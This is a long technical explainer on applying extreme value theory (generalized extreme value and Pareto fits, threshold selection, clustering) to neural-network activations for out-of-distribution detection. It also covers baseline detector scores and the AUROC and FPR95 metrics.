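# Extreme value theory applied to neural network activations for detecting anomalous inputs

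## Activations, anomalous inputs and how detectors are scored

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest and smallest values among random quantities. Hydrologists use it to estimate how often a river will rise above a given level. Machine-learning researchers use it to judge whether an input to a neural network resembles the data the network was trained on. A network computes its output through many intermediate numbers, called activations, and an input unlike the training data may produce unusually large or small activations.

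An ordinary image classifier needs a separate detector for anomalous inputs because it assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on, even when none of them fits. *XOOD* (Berglind, Das and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network trained only on horses and giraffes, which will label an elephant as one or the other. Researchers call the elephant an anomalous or out-of-distribution input, and they call inputs from the same source as the training data in-distribution, or ordinary. A detector gives every input a score and flags those on the wrong side of a threshold. Many detectors are "post-hoc", meaning that they work on a trained classifier without changing its weights.

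### From pixels to logits

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across it. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with large values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Each layer has many filters and produces one feature map, or channel, per filter. An activation function is then applied to each value, most often ReLU (ReLU(t) = max(0, t)), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Pooling then shrinks the maps by keeping the largest or the average value in each small patch.

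A typical convolutional network averages each of its last feature maps into a single number. The resulting list of numbers is the penultimate layer, also called the feature vector, and has 512 entries in ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. The final layer turns the feature vector f(x) into one raw score per class, called a logit. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) writes the logit for class c as w_c·f(x) + b_c, where w_c is a list of weights and b_c is a constant. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

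Suppose that a filter produces, before ReLU, a feature map with the rows (−2, 0, 1), (0, 7, 1) and (−1, 1, 2). Its global maximum is 7, its global minimum is −2 and its mean is 1. The maximum gives only the strength of the best match, so it would still be 7 if the 7 were in a corner or if all nine values were 7. The mean depends on all nine values but does not show how they are spread, so a map of nine ones has the same mean. The minimum gives the strength of the strongest mismatch, but not its position. ReLU removes this information because the minimum becomes 0, as it does for any map with at least one value at or below zero. The mean rises to 1.33.

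That is a good reason to measure the extremes before the activation function, as Berglind and colleagues do. They take one maximum and one minimum over a whole layer, rather than one pair per feature map, so a network with r activation layers gives 2r numbers. They plotted the maxima inside a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The maxima for ordinary images formed a single hump, while those for anomalous images could fall on either side of it. An anomaly can therefore produce activations that are too weak as well as too strong.

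### Kinds of anomalous input

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from covariate shift, in which the style or domain changes but the classes stay the same. In a driving example from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no bicycle category, while familiar objects at night are a covariate shift, which the system may still handle badly. Covariate shift includes inputs from another domain, such as sketches given to a network trained on photographs, and corrupted inputs, such as a blurred photograph of a known class. Many test sets mix the two shifts. For example, house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles differ from its training images in both class and appearance.

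Whether a detector should flag a covariate shift depends on the use. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because the correct label is still "dog". In factory inspection, an example from Yang and colleagues, the detector is meant to flag defects on a familiar product. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) presents tests in which corrupted images of known classes count as in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues did the same with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 15 types of corruption at five severities as well as changes of style. Every detector they tested performed poorly. Detectors that rely on the size of activations are likely to be vulnerable to such shifts, because a change in contrast can alter that size without changing the class.

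Open-set recognition covers only anomalous inputs from new classes. A system must reject these inputs and also classify inputs from known classes accurately.

Anomalies are also classed as near or far by how closely they resemble the training data. Near anomalies look like the known classes or are close to them in meaning, and far anomalies differ more plainly. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count other photographs of distinct objects as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. They found no clear line between near and far for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The claim that near anomalies are harder to detect is therefore partly true by construction on ImageNet.

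*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) argues that near anomalies activate class-specific features much as ordinary inputs do. This is a plausible reason why a score that summarises the whole feature vector hardly separates the two. It is also debatable whether some near anomalies should count as anomalies. The pickup trucks and wolves in CIFAR-100, for example, resemble the trucks and dogs in CIFAR-10, and Berglind and colleagues point out that a network that rejected all such inputs would generalise poorly.

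### Why a classifier can be confident about an anomaly

Softmax probabilities must add up to one across the known classes, so none is left for the possibility that an input belongs to no known class. Softmax also exponentiates the logits, which magnifies modest differences between them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

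The structure of ReLU networks also contributes to overconfidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that moving far enough in almost any direction in input space leads to near-certain predictions. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region. From then on, every logit changes linearly with α, and so do the gaps between logits. If two classes have logits 2α and α, the top probability is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. The proof requires the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear function in a region.

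Pixels have a limited range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but networks can still be overconfident within that range. The same researchers scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the legal range. The network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images. It was less confident on natural anomalies, with an average top probability of 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.95 on its own test images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the limiting case by adding an extra class designed to dominate the others far from the data.

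Overconfidence can also show up in the network's activations. The final layer is linear and its weights are fixed, so a logit can grow without limit only if some activation in the penultimate layer does too. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) proves that one form of overconfident prediction entails extreme activations in that layer. But a confident mistake can also occur without extreme activations, for example on a near anomaly.

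### Five scores that serve as yardsticks

New detectors usually have to beat some of five simpler scores. Three of them need only the logits.

Maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability of the predicted class, and a low value suggests an anomaly. Maximum logit is the largest raw score before softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed it because a network with many similar classes spreads its probability among lookalikes, so that a perfectly familiar image gets a low top probability. Energy, the proposal of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits z₁, …, z_K:

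E(x) = −T · log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. Low energy suggests an ordinary input, so it is convenient to work with −E. Three invented inputs to a three-class network bring out the differences:

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | −Energy (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 4 | 0.987 | 9 | 9.01 |
| 6, 1, 1 | 0.987 | 6 | 6.01 |
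| 9, 9, 2 | 0.500 | 9 | 9.69 |

The top two rows have the same softmax output because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair from real data, in which a CIFAR-10 image and a house number received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The bottom row could be a familiar dog that might be either of two similar breeds, and only softmax makes it look doubtful. Raw logits are also flawed, because some classes get systematically larger logits than others regardless of the evidence in the image. *TriScore* (2026) tries to correct this.

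The remaining two scores measure distance in the penultimate layer. For the Mahalanobis distance, Lee and colleagues compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how features vary and move together within classes. The score is the smallest value, over all classes, of

(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which ordinary inputs vary a lot. With two uncorrelated features of variance 4 and 1, a departure of 2 along the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance, and the same departure along the second adds 2²/1 = 4. The method assumes that each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested and rejected this assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*.

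Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The scaling discards the size of the vector. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) adds the layer-wise maxima and minima partly to recover that information.

### AUROC and FPR95

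Papers in this field mainly report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random ordinary input, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. FPR95 is the share of anomalies the detector accepts as ordinary when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, so lower is better.

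In a small example, a detector scores 20 ordinary inputs and four anomalies. Of the ordinary inputs, 18 have an anomaly score of 2, one has 5 and one has 8. The anomalies have scores of 2, 4, 6 and 9. The anomaly at 9 scores higher than all 20 ordinary inputs, the one at 6 higher than 19, and the one at 4 higher than 18. The one at 2 ties with 18, which counts as 9. The total is 66 out of 80 pairs of an anomaly and an ordinary input, so the AUROC is 82.5%. To accept 95% of the ordinary inputs, or 19 of the 20, the threshold must accept scores up to 5. This also accepts the anomalies at 2 and 4, so FPR95 is 50%.

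FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in which inputs they treat as "positive". The definition above treats ordinary inputs as positive, as do Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues treat anomalies as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. In the invented example, the detector must catch all four anomalies to reach at least 95%. The threshold then drops to 2, the detector flags all 20 ordinary inputs, and FPR95 is 100% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

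It is also the measure in which Zhang and colleagues compared the five scores on the same networks:

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
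| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |

No score is best on every benchmark. Nearest-neighbour distance leads on CIFAR-10 but falls behind the logit scores on ImageNet's near anomalies, where Mahalanobis distance does little better than chance. Near anomalies are usually harder to detect than far ones, although with CIFAR-100 as the training set, maximum softmax probability did slightly better on near anomalies (80.27) than on far ones (77.76). The usual gap persists in newer systems. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a detector built on a model of images and text. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it separates handwritten digits perfectly and reaches 91.81 on CIFAR-100.

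FPR95 and AUROC can rank two detectors differently. AUROC averages over all thresholds, although a detector in use runs at only one. In tests by Liu and colleagues on images of house numbers, the energy score did better than maximum softmax probability on FPR95 (35.59% against 48.49%) but worse on AUROC (90.96 against 91.89).

### When anomalies are rare

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common anomalies are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalous. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs raises 4,995 false alarms. If the detector's FPR95 is 50%, it catches 50 anomalies, so about 1% of its 5,045 alarms are real. Catching all 100 would raise that share to only about 2%. Accuracy is also misleading here, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal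 when the two groups differ greatly in size, so they also reported a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are real.

Raising the share of alarms that are real requires a much stricter threshold. If only one ordinary input in 1,000 set off the detector, there would be about 100 false alarms. If the detector still caught 50 anomalies, one alarm in three would be real, though a stricter threshold will often catch fewer. But data are scarce at such a threshold, since only about ten of 10,000 ordinary inputs held back for calibration lie beyond it, and an even stricter threshold may lie beyond them all. Extreme value theory provides a model for this sparse end of the distribution.

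## What extreme value theory proves about maxima and tails

Extreme value theory rests on two limit theorems, one for the largest of many random values and one for how far values exceed a high threshold.

### The largest of many draws

If a single draw from a distribution is at most x with probability F(x), then the maximum of n independent draws is at most x with probability F(x)ⁿ, because every draw must be at most x. This formula is exact, but using it requires knowing F far out in the tail, where small errors in F cause large errors in F(x)ⁿ. With 1,000 draws, F(x) = 0.999 gives a probability of 0.368, while F(x) = 0.998 gives 0.135.

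As n grows, F(x)ⁿ shrinks to zero at any x that a draw can exceed, which shows only that the maximum Mₙ approaches the top of its range. Smith and Weissman explain in *Extreme Values* that the solution is to subtract a number bₙ from Mₙ and divide by a positive number aₙ, both chosen so that the distribution of the result converges as n grows. The central limit theorem rescales averages in the same way.

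Fisher and Tippett stated the resulting theorem in 1928, and Gnedenko proved it rigorously in 1943. If (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ has a limiting distribution, and that limit is non-degenerate (not concentrated on a single value), then it is a generalized extreme value distribution, or GEV:

H(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ shifts the curve along the axis, the scale σ > 0 stretches it, and the shape ξ determines how its tails behave. The formula applies where the expression in square brackets is positive, and at ξ = 0 it becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}. In practice, the analyst doesn't need to know aₙ and bₙ, because they affect only the location and scale, which are estimated from data.

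The sign of ξ separates three cases. The examples below come from a longer list in Bücher and Zhou (2018), *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*.

| Case | Shape | Upper tail of the limit | Draws whose maxima lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | ξ = 0 | Falls off exponentially | Exponential, normal, gamma |
| Fréchet | ξ > 0 | Heavy, falling off like x^(−1/ξ) | Cauchy (ξ = 1), Student's t with ν degrees of freedom (ξ = 1/ν) |
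| Reversed Weibull | ξ < 0 | Stops at μ − σ/ξ | Uniform (ξ = −1) |

Two calculations show how non-zero values of the shape parameter ξ arise. For uniform draws between 0 and 1, the probability that the maximum is at most 1 − t/n is (1 − t/n)ⁿ, which tends to e^(−t). The maximum therefore approaches 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For draws that exceed x with probability 1/x (x ≥ 1), the probability that the maximum is at most nx is (1 − 1/(nx))ⁿ, which tends to exp(−1/x). In this case the maximum grows in proportion to n, and ξ = 1.

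The GEV family is so small because one can take a maximum in stages. The largest of 1,000 draws is the largest of ten maxima, each over 100 draws. If maxima over long blocks have a limiting distribution, the maximum of ten of them must have that same distribution, apart from a change of location and scale. Only GEV distributions have this property, known as max-stability. *How long should a block be?* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) shows that the maximum of m independent draws from a GEV distribution with scale σ and shape ξ has the same shape and a scale of σm^ξ. With m = 10, the scale stays the same if ξ = 0, is multiplied by 1.58 if ξ = 0.2, and is multiplied by 0.63 if ξ = −0.2.

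The theorem restricts the form a limit can take but does not guarantee that a limit exists. One counterexample is the number of tosses of a fair coin up to the first head. The maximum of n such counts is a whole number, and most of its probability sits on a handful of whole numbers near log₂ n, however large n becomes, so no rescaling makes its distribution approach a smooth GEV curve. A continuous distribution can also lack a GEV limit, for example if its probability of exceeding x falls only as fast as 1/log x. Such cases are unusual. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, noted that such a limit exists for all common continuous distributions.

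### Minima

Minima need no separate theory, because the smallest of several numbers is minus the largest of their negatives. In the small feature map of the previous section, whose entries run from −2 to 7, the negated entries run from −7 to 2. Their maximum is 2, so the original minimum is −2. If a GEV distribution H fits the maxima of the negated values, then

P(minimum ≤ y) ≈ 1 − H(−y)

The shape parameter ξ in H now describes the lower tail of the original values, which can differ from the upper tail. Exponential draws, for example, have no upper limit but cannot fall below zero. Their maxima lead to ξ = 0 and their minima to ξ = −1. A detector that uses both extremes therefore needs two separate fits.

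The sign change also explains the name "reversed Weibull". Smith and Weissman recount that Weibull, an engineer, derived the ordinary Weibull distribution for the strength of a system that fails at its weakest element. That distribution describes minima and has a lower limit. Changing the sign gives its mirror image, which describes maxima and has an upper limit.

ReLU activations violate the condition for minima. If each activation has a fixed chance of being exactly zero, the minimum of many independent activations is almost certain to be zero, so the limiting distribution is degenerate.

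### Fast and slow convergence

A limit theorem is useful at a given n only if the distribution of the maximum is already close to its limit, and for exponential draws it gets close quickly. A single draw is at most x with probability 1 − e^(−x), so the maximum of n draws is at most x with probability (1 − e^(−x))ⁿ. Substituting x = log n + z turns this into (1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel distribution. The maximum grows like log n, while its spread approaches a constant.

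Consider 49 independent draws, one for each position in a 7 × 7 feature map. Each draw exceeds 6 with probability e^(−6) = 0.002479, so the exact probability that the maximum is at most 6 is 0.997521⁴⁹ = 0.8855. The Gumbel approximation gives exp(−49 × 0.002479) = 0.8856. The two differ by at most about 0.006 at any threshold.

The Gumbel approximation can have a large relative error even where its absolute error is small. The exact probability that the maximum of the 49 draws is at most 1 is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the approximation gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 90 times as much. According to *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (2019), the approximation fails in this way at values well below log n, where the maximum hardly ever falls. The error is harmless in flood engineering, which is concerned with large maxima, but it matters more for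 a detector that treats an unusually weak maximum as a sign of an anomaly and ranks inputs by how improbable that maximum is.

Normal draws also lead to the Gumbel distribution, but far more slowly. Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, use the standard constants aₙ = 1/√(2 log n) and

bₙ = √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n))

The table shows the probability that the maximum is at most bₙ. In the Gumbel limit, this probability is e^(−1) ≈ 0.368. For the exponential draws, bₙ is log n.

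| Number of draws | Exponential, exact | Normal, exact | Gumbel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.364 | 0.407 | 0.368 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.368 | 0.391 | 0.368 |

For normal draws, increasing the sample size from 49 to a million reduces the error only from 0.039 to 0.023. As Lei and colleagues recount, Hall proved in 1979 that no choice of constants makes the largest error shrink faster than 1/log n, which only halves between a thousand draws and a million. According to *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012), even a million draws may be too few for some other distributions in the Gumbel case.

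Another GEV distribution can fit normal maxima well even though they converge slowly to the Gumbel. *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications)* (2024) reports that Fisher and Tippett found a slightly negative shape fits these maxima better than the limiting value of zero. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) gives the shape for the maximum of n draws as roughly −1/(2 log n), which is −0.13 for 49 draws and −0.04 for a million. Using this shape instead of zero reduces the error from order 1/log n to order 1/(log n)². Belzile and Davison found such an approximation nearly indistinguishable from the true distribution of the maximum of only 30 normal draws.

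An analyst should therefore estimate ξ from the data, even when its theoretical limiting value is zero, although the estimate is then harder to interpret. A negative ξ implies an upper limit, but a fit to maxima of normal draws will usually produce a negative ξ even though normal variables have no upper limit. A negative estimate for a network's activations is therefore only weak evidence that the activations are bounded above.

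### The tail above a threshold

A maximum uses one value from each group of draws and discards the rest, including any that are nearly as large. The other theorem concerns every value above a threshold u. Balkema and de Haan published it in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. As u approaches the top of the range, the excess y = X − u of those values that exceed u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, or GPD:

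P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

For ξ = 0 the right-hand side is e^(−y/σ). The theorem holds under the same condition as the theorem for maxima. The shape ξ is the same in both, but the scale is different and depends on u.

A rough derivation explains the connection. If the GEV approximation holds for the maximum of n draws, then F(x)ⁿ ≈ H(x). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −log F(x) is close to 1 − F(x) when F(x) is close to 1, gives

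n · P(X > x) ≈ [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Dividing this expression at x = u + y by its value at x = u cancels n and leaves the GPD formula, with the scale σ replaced by σ + ξ(u − μ).

To get the probability that any ordinary value exceeds x, and not only a value already above u, one multiplies by the share p of values above the threshold:

P(X > x) ≈ p(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Many values exceed a moderate threshold u, so the analyst can estimate p by counting them and needs the model only beyond u. Suppose 5% of ordinary inputs have an anomaly score above u, so p = 0.05, and σ = 1. The table shows the formula's results for a score 4 units above u. The last column instead shows how far above u a detector must set its alarm so that one ordinary input in 1,000 triggers it.

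| Shape ξ | P(X > u + 4) | Expected false alarms among 100,000 ordinary inputs | Distance above u for one false alarm in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0026 | 265 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 0.0009 | 92 | 3.9 |
| −0.2 | 0.000016 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The heavy tail gives a probability about 165 times that of the bounded one, although all three models put the same number of scores above u. With ξ = −0.2, the model has an upper limit of u + 5 and assigns zero probability to ordinary inputs scoring above it. A detector that used this zero probability without adjustment would treat every score above the limit as proof of an anomaly.

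These probabilities measure how rare a score is among ordinary inputs, not how likely an input is to be anomalous. Extreme value theory cannot be used to determine how common anomalies are or what scores they get.

### Fitting the two models

The block maxima method divides the data into blocks of equal length and fits a GEV to the largest value from each block. The peaks-over-threshold method fits a GPD to the amounts by which values exceed a threshold. *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory* (Ferreira and de Haan, 2013) notes that block maxima are practical when only the maxima are available, as in long historical records, or when the data fall naturally into periods. Activations also come in natural blocks, since each feature map yields one maximum per input. A detector that reduces each input to a single score has no such blocks, so peaks over threshold suits it better.

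Both methods usually rely on maximum likelihood, which selects the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability density. For k excesses y₁, …, y_k, the function to maximise is

ℓ(σ, ξ) = −k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

When ξ = 0, the log-likelihood ℓ becomes −k log σ − Σyᵢ/σ, and the σ that maximizes it is the average excess. For the excesses 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, the average is 1.5 and ℓ is −5.62, compared with −6 at σ = 1 and −6.39 at σ = 3. When ξ is also unknown, a computer has to search for the best pair of ξ and σ.

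The search can go wrong when ξ is negative, because the upper limit of the distribution then depends on the parameters. Moving that limit down to the largest observation can make the likelihood infinite, but the resulting model is useless for prediction. Software therefore looks for a local maximum. Bücher and Zhou's summary of the theory says that the estimates converge on the true value as data accumulate if ξ is above −1. If ξ is above −1/2, their errors also become approximately normal, which is required for standard errors.

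Maximum likelihood also assumes that block maxima follow a GEV exactly, although they follow it only approximately. *Maximum likelihood estimators for the extreme value index* (2013) justifies using the method anyway, assuming only the condition of the limit theorem.

Many statisticians prefer peaks over threshold to block maxima because a block can contain several large values and block maxima keeps only the largest. Bücher and Zhou agree only in part, because either method can converge faster, depending on the distribution. In the cases they reviewed where both converge at the same rate, block maxima estimates had lower variance but more bias for the same number of observations. When each method used its best number of observations, maximum likelihood with peaks over threshold had the smallest total error.

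### Choosing the threshold or block length

The theorem for excesses holds in the limit of a high threshold. If the threshold is too low, values from the middle of the distribution bias the fit, and more data will not remove that bias. If it is too high, few points remain and the estimate varies widely from sample to sample.

In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) isolated the bias by fitting GPDs to ten million normal values above each of three thresholds. The fitted ξ was −0.123 with the threshold at the top 10% of the distribution, −0.117 at the top 5% and −0.088 at the top 1%, while the limiting value is zero. The fits still matched the true distribution of the excesses well, down to about one excess in 10,000, so a biased shape can give accurate probabilities within that range.

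With k excesses, the estimated shape has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary inputs and the true ξ is zero. A threshold at the top 5% leaves 500 excesses and gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09. A threshold at the top 0.5% leaves only 50 excesses and widens the margin to ±0.28. That range includes all three shapes in the table above, whose probabilities differ by a factor of 165.

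One way to look for a suitable threshold uses a stability property of the GPD. If the model holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The average excess over v is then

(σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ)

provided that ξ is below 1. Plotted against v, this is a straight line. With σ = 1 and ξ = 0.2, the average excess rises from 1.25 at u to 2.25 at u + 4. With ξ = 0 it stays at 1, and with ξ = −0.2 it falls from 0.83 to 0.17. The analyst plots the averages from the data and looks for the point where they begin to follow a line. Another common plot shows the estimated ξ at a series of thresholds, and the analyst looks for the point where it levels off. Both plots become noisy at the right-hand end, where few observations remain, and neighbouring points share most of their data.

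Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 threshold-selection procedures and found none that was best across all distributions. In their simulations, an idealised procedure given the right answer usually put the threshold between the 87th and 90th percentiles when the aim was to estimate the 99.9th. Many automatic procedures chose the lowest threshold available. They also pointed out that most distributions change gradually from middle to tail, so there is no "correct threshold". Theory requires the share of data above the threshold to shrink as the sample grows, so always using the top 5%, for example, has no general justification.

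For their 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova, the procedures that fit a GPD or an extension of it gave thresholds between 13.6 and 53.1 millimetres. The estimated shape parameter ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but the estimated daily rainfall expected once in 100 years varied only from 108 to 125 millimetres. This is encouraging for a detector, because the alarm level matters more than the shape.

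Procedures based on the Hill estimator were much less consistent, giving 100-year levels from 48 to 348 millimetres. This estimator divides each of the largest values by the threshold and averages the logarithms of the results. It assumes a heavy tail (ξ > 0), and adding a constant to all the data changes its estimate. That makes it a poor match for logits, since softmax depends only on the differences between them.

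A detector that fits a separate tail to each of 512 channels needs 512 thresholds, which is too many to choose by inspecting plots. Belzile and Davison accept that applications with many series need some automation, and they suggest that related series should probably have similar thresholds.

Block length involves the same trade-off. Shorter blocks give more maxima, but the distribution of those maxima is further from a GEV. Belzile and Davison analysed 921 daily maximum wind gusts from a weather station in California, where the strongest gust on record was 92 miles per hour. A GEV fitted to the daily values predicted 50-year gusts far above that record. With blocks of four days or more, the predictions roughly agreed, and the median 50-year gust was 87 miles per hour, with a 95% interval from 83 to 105. Fitting a GEV to the maxima of feature maps leaves less freedom to choose the block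 length, because the network's architecture fixes the number of activations in each map.

### What dependence does

Both theorems assume independent draws from one distribution, but statisticians have extended them to stationary sequences, in which every value has the same distribution and the dependence between two values is determined only by how far apart they are. The main requirement is that extremes far apart in the sequence are nearly independent. Nearby values may still be strongly related, so large values can arrive in clusters.

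Leadbetter's extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this clustering. When it exists, the maximum of n dependent values behaves approximately like the maximum of nθ independent ones:

P(Mₙ ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(nθ)

Berghaus and Bücher (2016), in *Weak convergence of a pseudo maximum likelihood estimator for the extremal index*, describe the extremal index θ as the reciprocal of the expected cluster size. Suppose each of 49 independent exponential draws appears twice in a row, giving a sequence of 98 entries. Large values then come in pairs, so θ = 1/2. The repeats don't change the maximum, so the probability that it is at most 6 is still 0.8855. Treating the 98 entries as independent would give 0.8855² = 0.784 and overstate the chance of a large maximum.

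If θ is positive, the limit remains a GEV with the same shape, and only the location and scale can change. Bücher and Zhou explain that this affects the two methods differently. A GEV fitted directly to block maxima already includes the effect of clustering, so the analyst can predict future maxima of blocks of the same length without knowing θ, but needs θ to recover the distribution of single values from the maxima. A GPD fitted to excesses still gives the right tail for single values, but the estimates usually vary more than they would with independent data, which makes standard errors that assume independence too small.

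When a detector examines inputs in sequence, clustering groups its false alarms into bursts without changing their expected number. With θ = 0.1, 100 false alarms arrive in about ten bursts, averaging ten alarms each.

An extremal index θ of 1 means that extremes do not cluster in the limit, but the values may still be dependent. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) points to several dependent sequences for which θ = 1. If all the values in a block are copies of a single draw, the maximum is that draw, so its distribution can be anything, and a longer block brings it no closer to a GEV.

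Non-stationary sequences are harder to handle. Parts of the theory extend to them, but *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) notes that even defining an extremal index is difficult when the distribution changes with position, as it may between the centre and the edge of a feature map.

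## Whether activations meet the assumptions

### Positions in one map and maxima over many inputs

A detector can collect activations in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can take the values at every position of one feature map for one input, which gives 49 numbers for a 7 × 7 map. Or it can take one summary value per input, such as the map's maximum, which gives 10,000 numbers for 10,000 photographs.

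By the theorem for maxima, the global maximum approximately follows a GEV if the activations at the 49 positions behave like independent draws from one distribution and 49 draws are enough. The analyst would then have a theoretical reason to fit a GEV to the 10,000 maxima.

Analysing the 10,000 maxima assumes that the inputs are independent of each other. Photographs taken separately come close to this, but consecutive video frames or several crops of one photograph do not. If the inputs are independent and come from one source, their maxima are independent draws from a single distribution G, even if the positions within each map depend strongly on each other. G need not be a GEV, but the theorem for excesses applies to it, as to any distribution that meets the theorem's condition. A GPD can therefore describe the largest global maxima and, after a change of sign, the smallest. A GEV can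 also describe the largest global maximum in each batch of, say, 100 inputs.

An analyst can still fit a GEV directly to the 10,000 maxima, and the fit may look good even though the theorem doesn't support it. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part shared by the whole map, such as the effect of the photograph's brightness, and a part of its own, both normal with the same variance. The largest of the 49 separate parts varies little between inputs, so the shared part accounts for about four-fifths of the variance of the global maximum. The maxima are therefore close to normal, and get closer as the map grows. A GEV with ξ = −0.28 has no skew and looks much like a normal curve, so a histogram would hardly show the mistake. But that GEV has an upper limit 3.2 standard deviations above its mean, and about 60 in 100,000 normal values lie beyond it. A detector based on the fitted curve would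 assign all of those values zero probability.

The single hump that Berglind and colleagues saw in their layer-wide maxima is consistent with a GEV, but also with a normal distribution and many others. They apply a power transform that makes the hump more symmetric and then compute a Mahalanobis distance, as do Rajasekaran and colleagues. Neither group fits an extreme value distribution, so their detectors don't depend on extreme value theory even though they use extreme values.

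Berglind and colleagues' procedure depends on new ordinary inputs resembling the reference inputs, but they compute their statistics only from training images that the network classifies correctly. The network misclassifies some new ordinary images and was not trained on any of them, so a threshold set on the training images may raise more false alarms than intended. Ordinary images held back from training are a safer reference set.

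### Neighbouring positions

Activations at neighbouring positions are usually correlated because they depend on many of the same inputs. When a 3 × 3 filter moves one step, six of the nine values under it stay the same. If those values were pure noise and all nine weights were equal, the correlation between neighbours would be 2/3, falling to 1/3 at two steps and zero at three. For the same noise, a vertical-edge filter with columns of −1, 0 and 1 would give a correlation of zero at one horizontal step and −1/2 at two. Nearby pixels in real images also tend to be alike, which adds further correlation.

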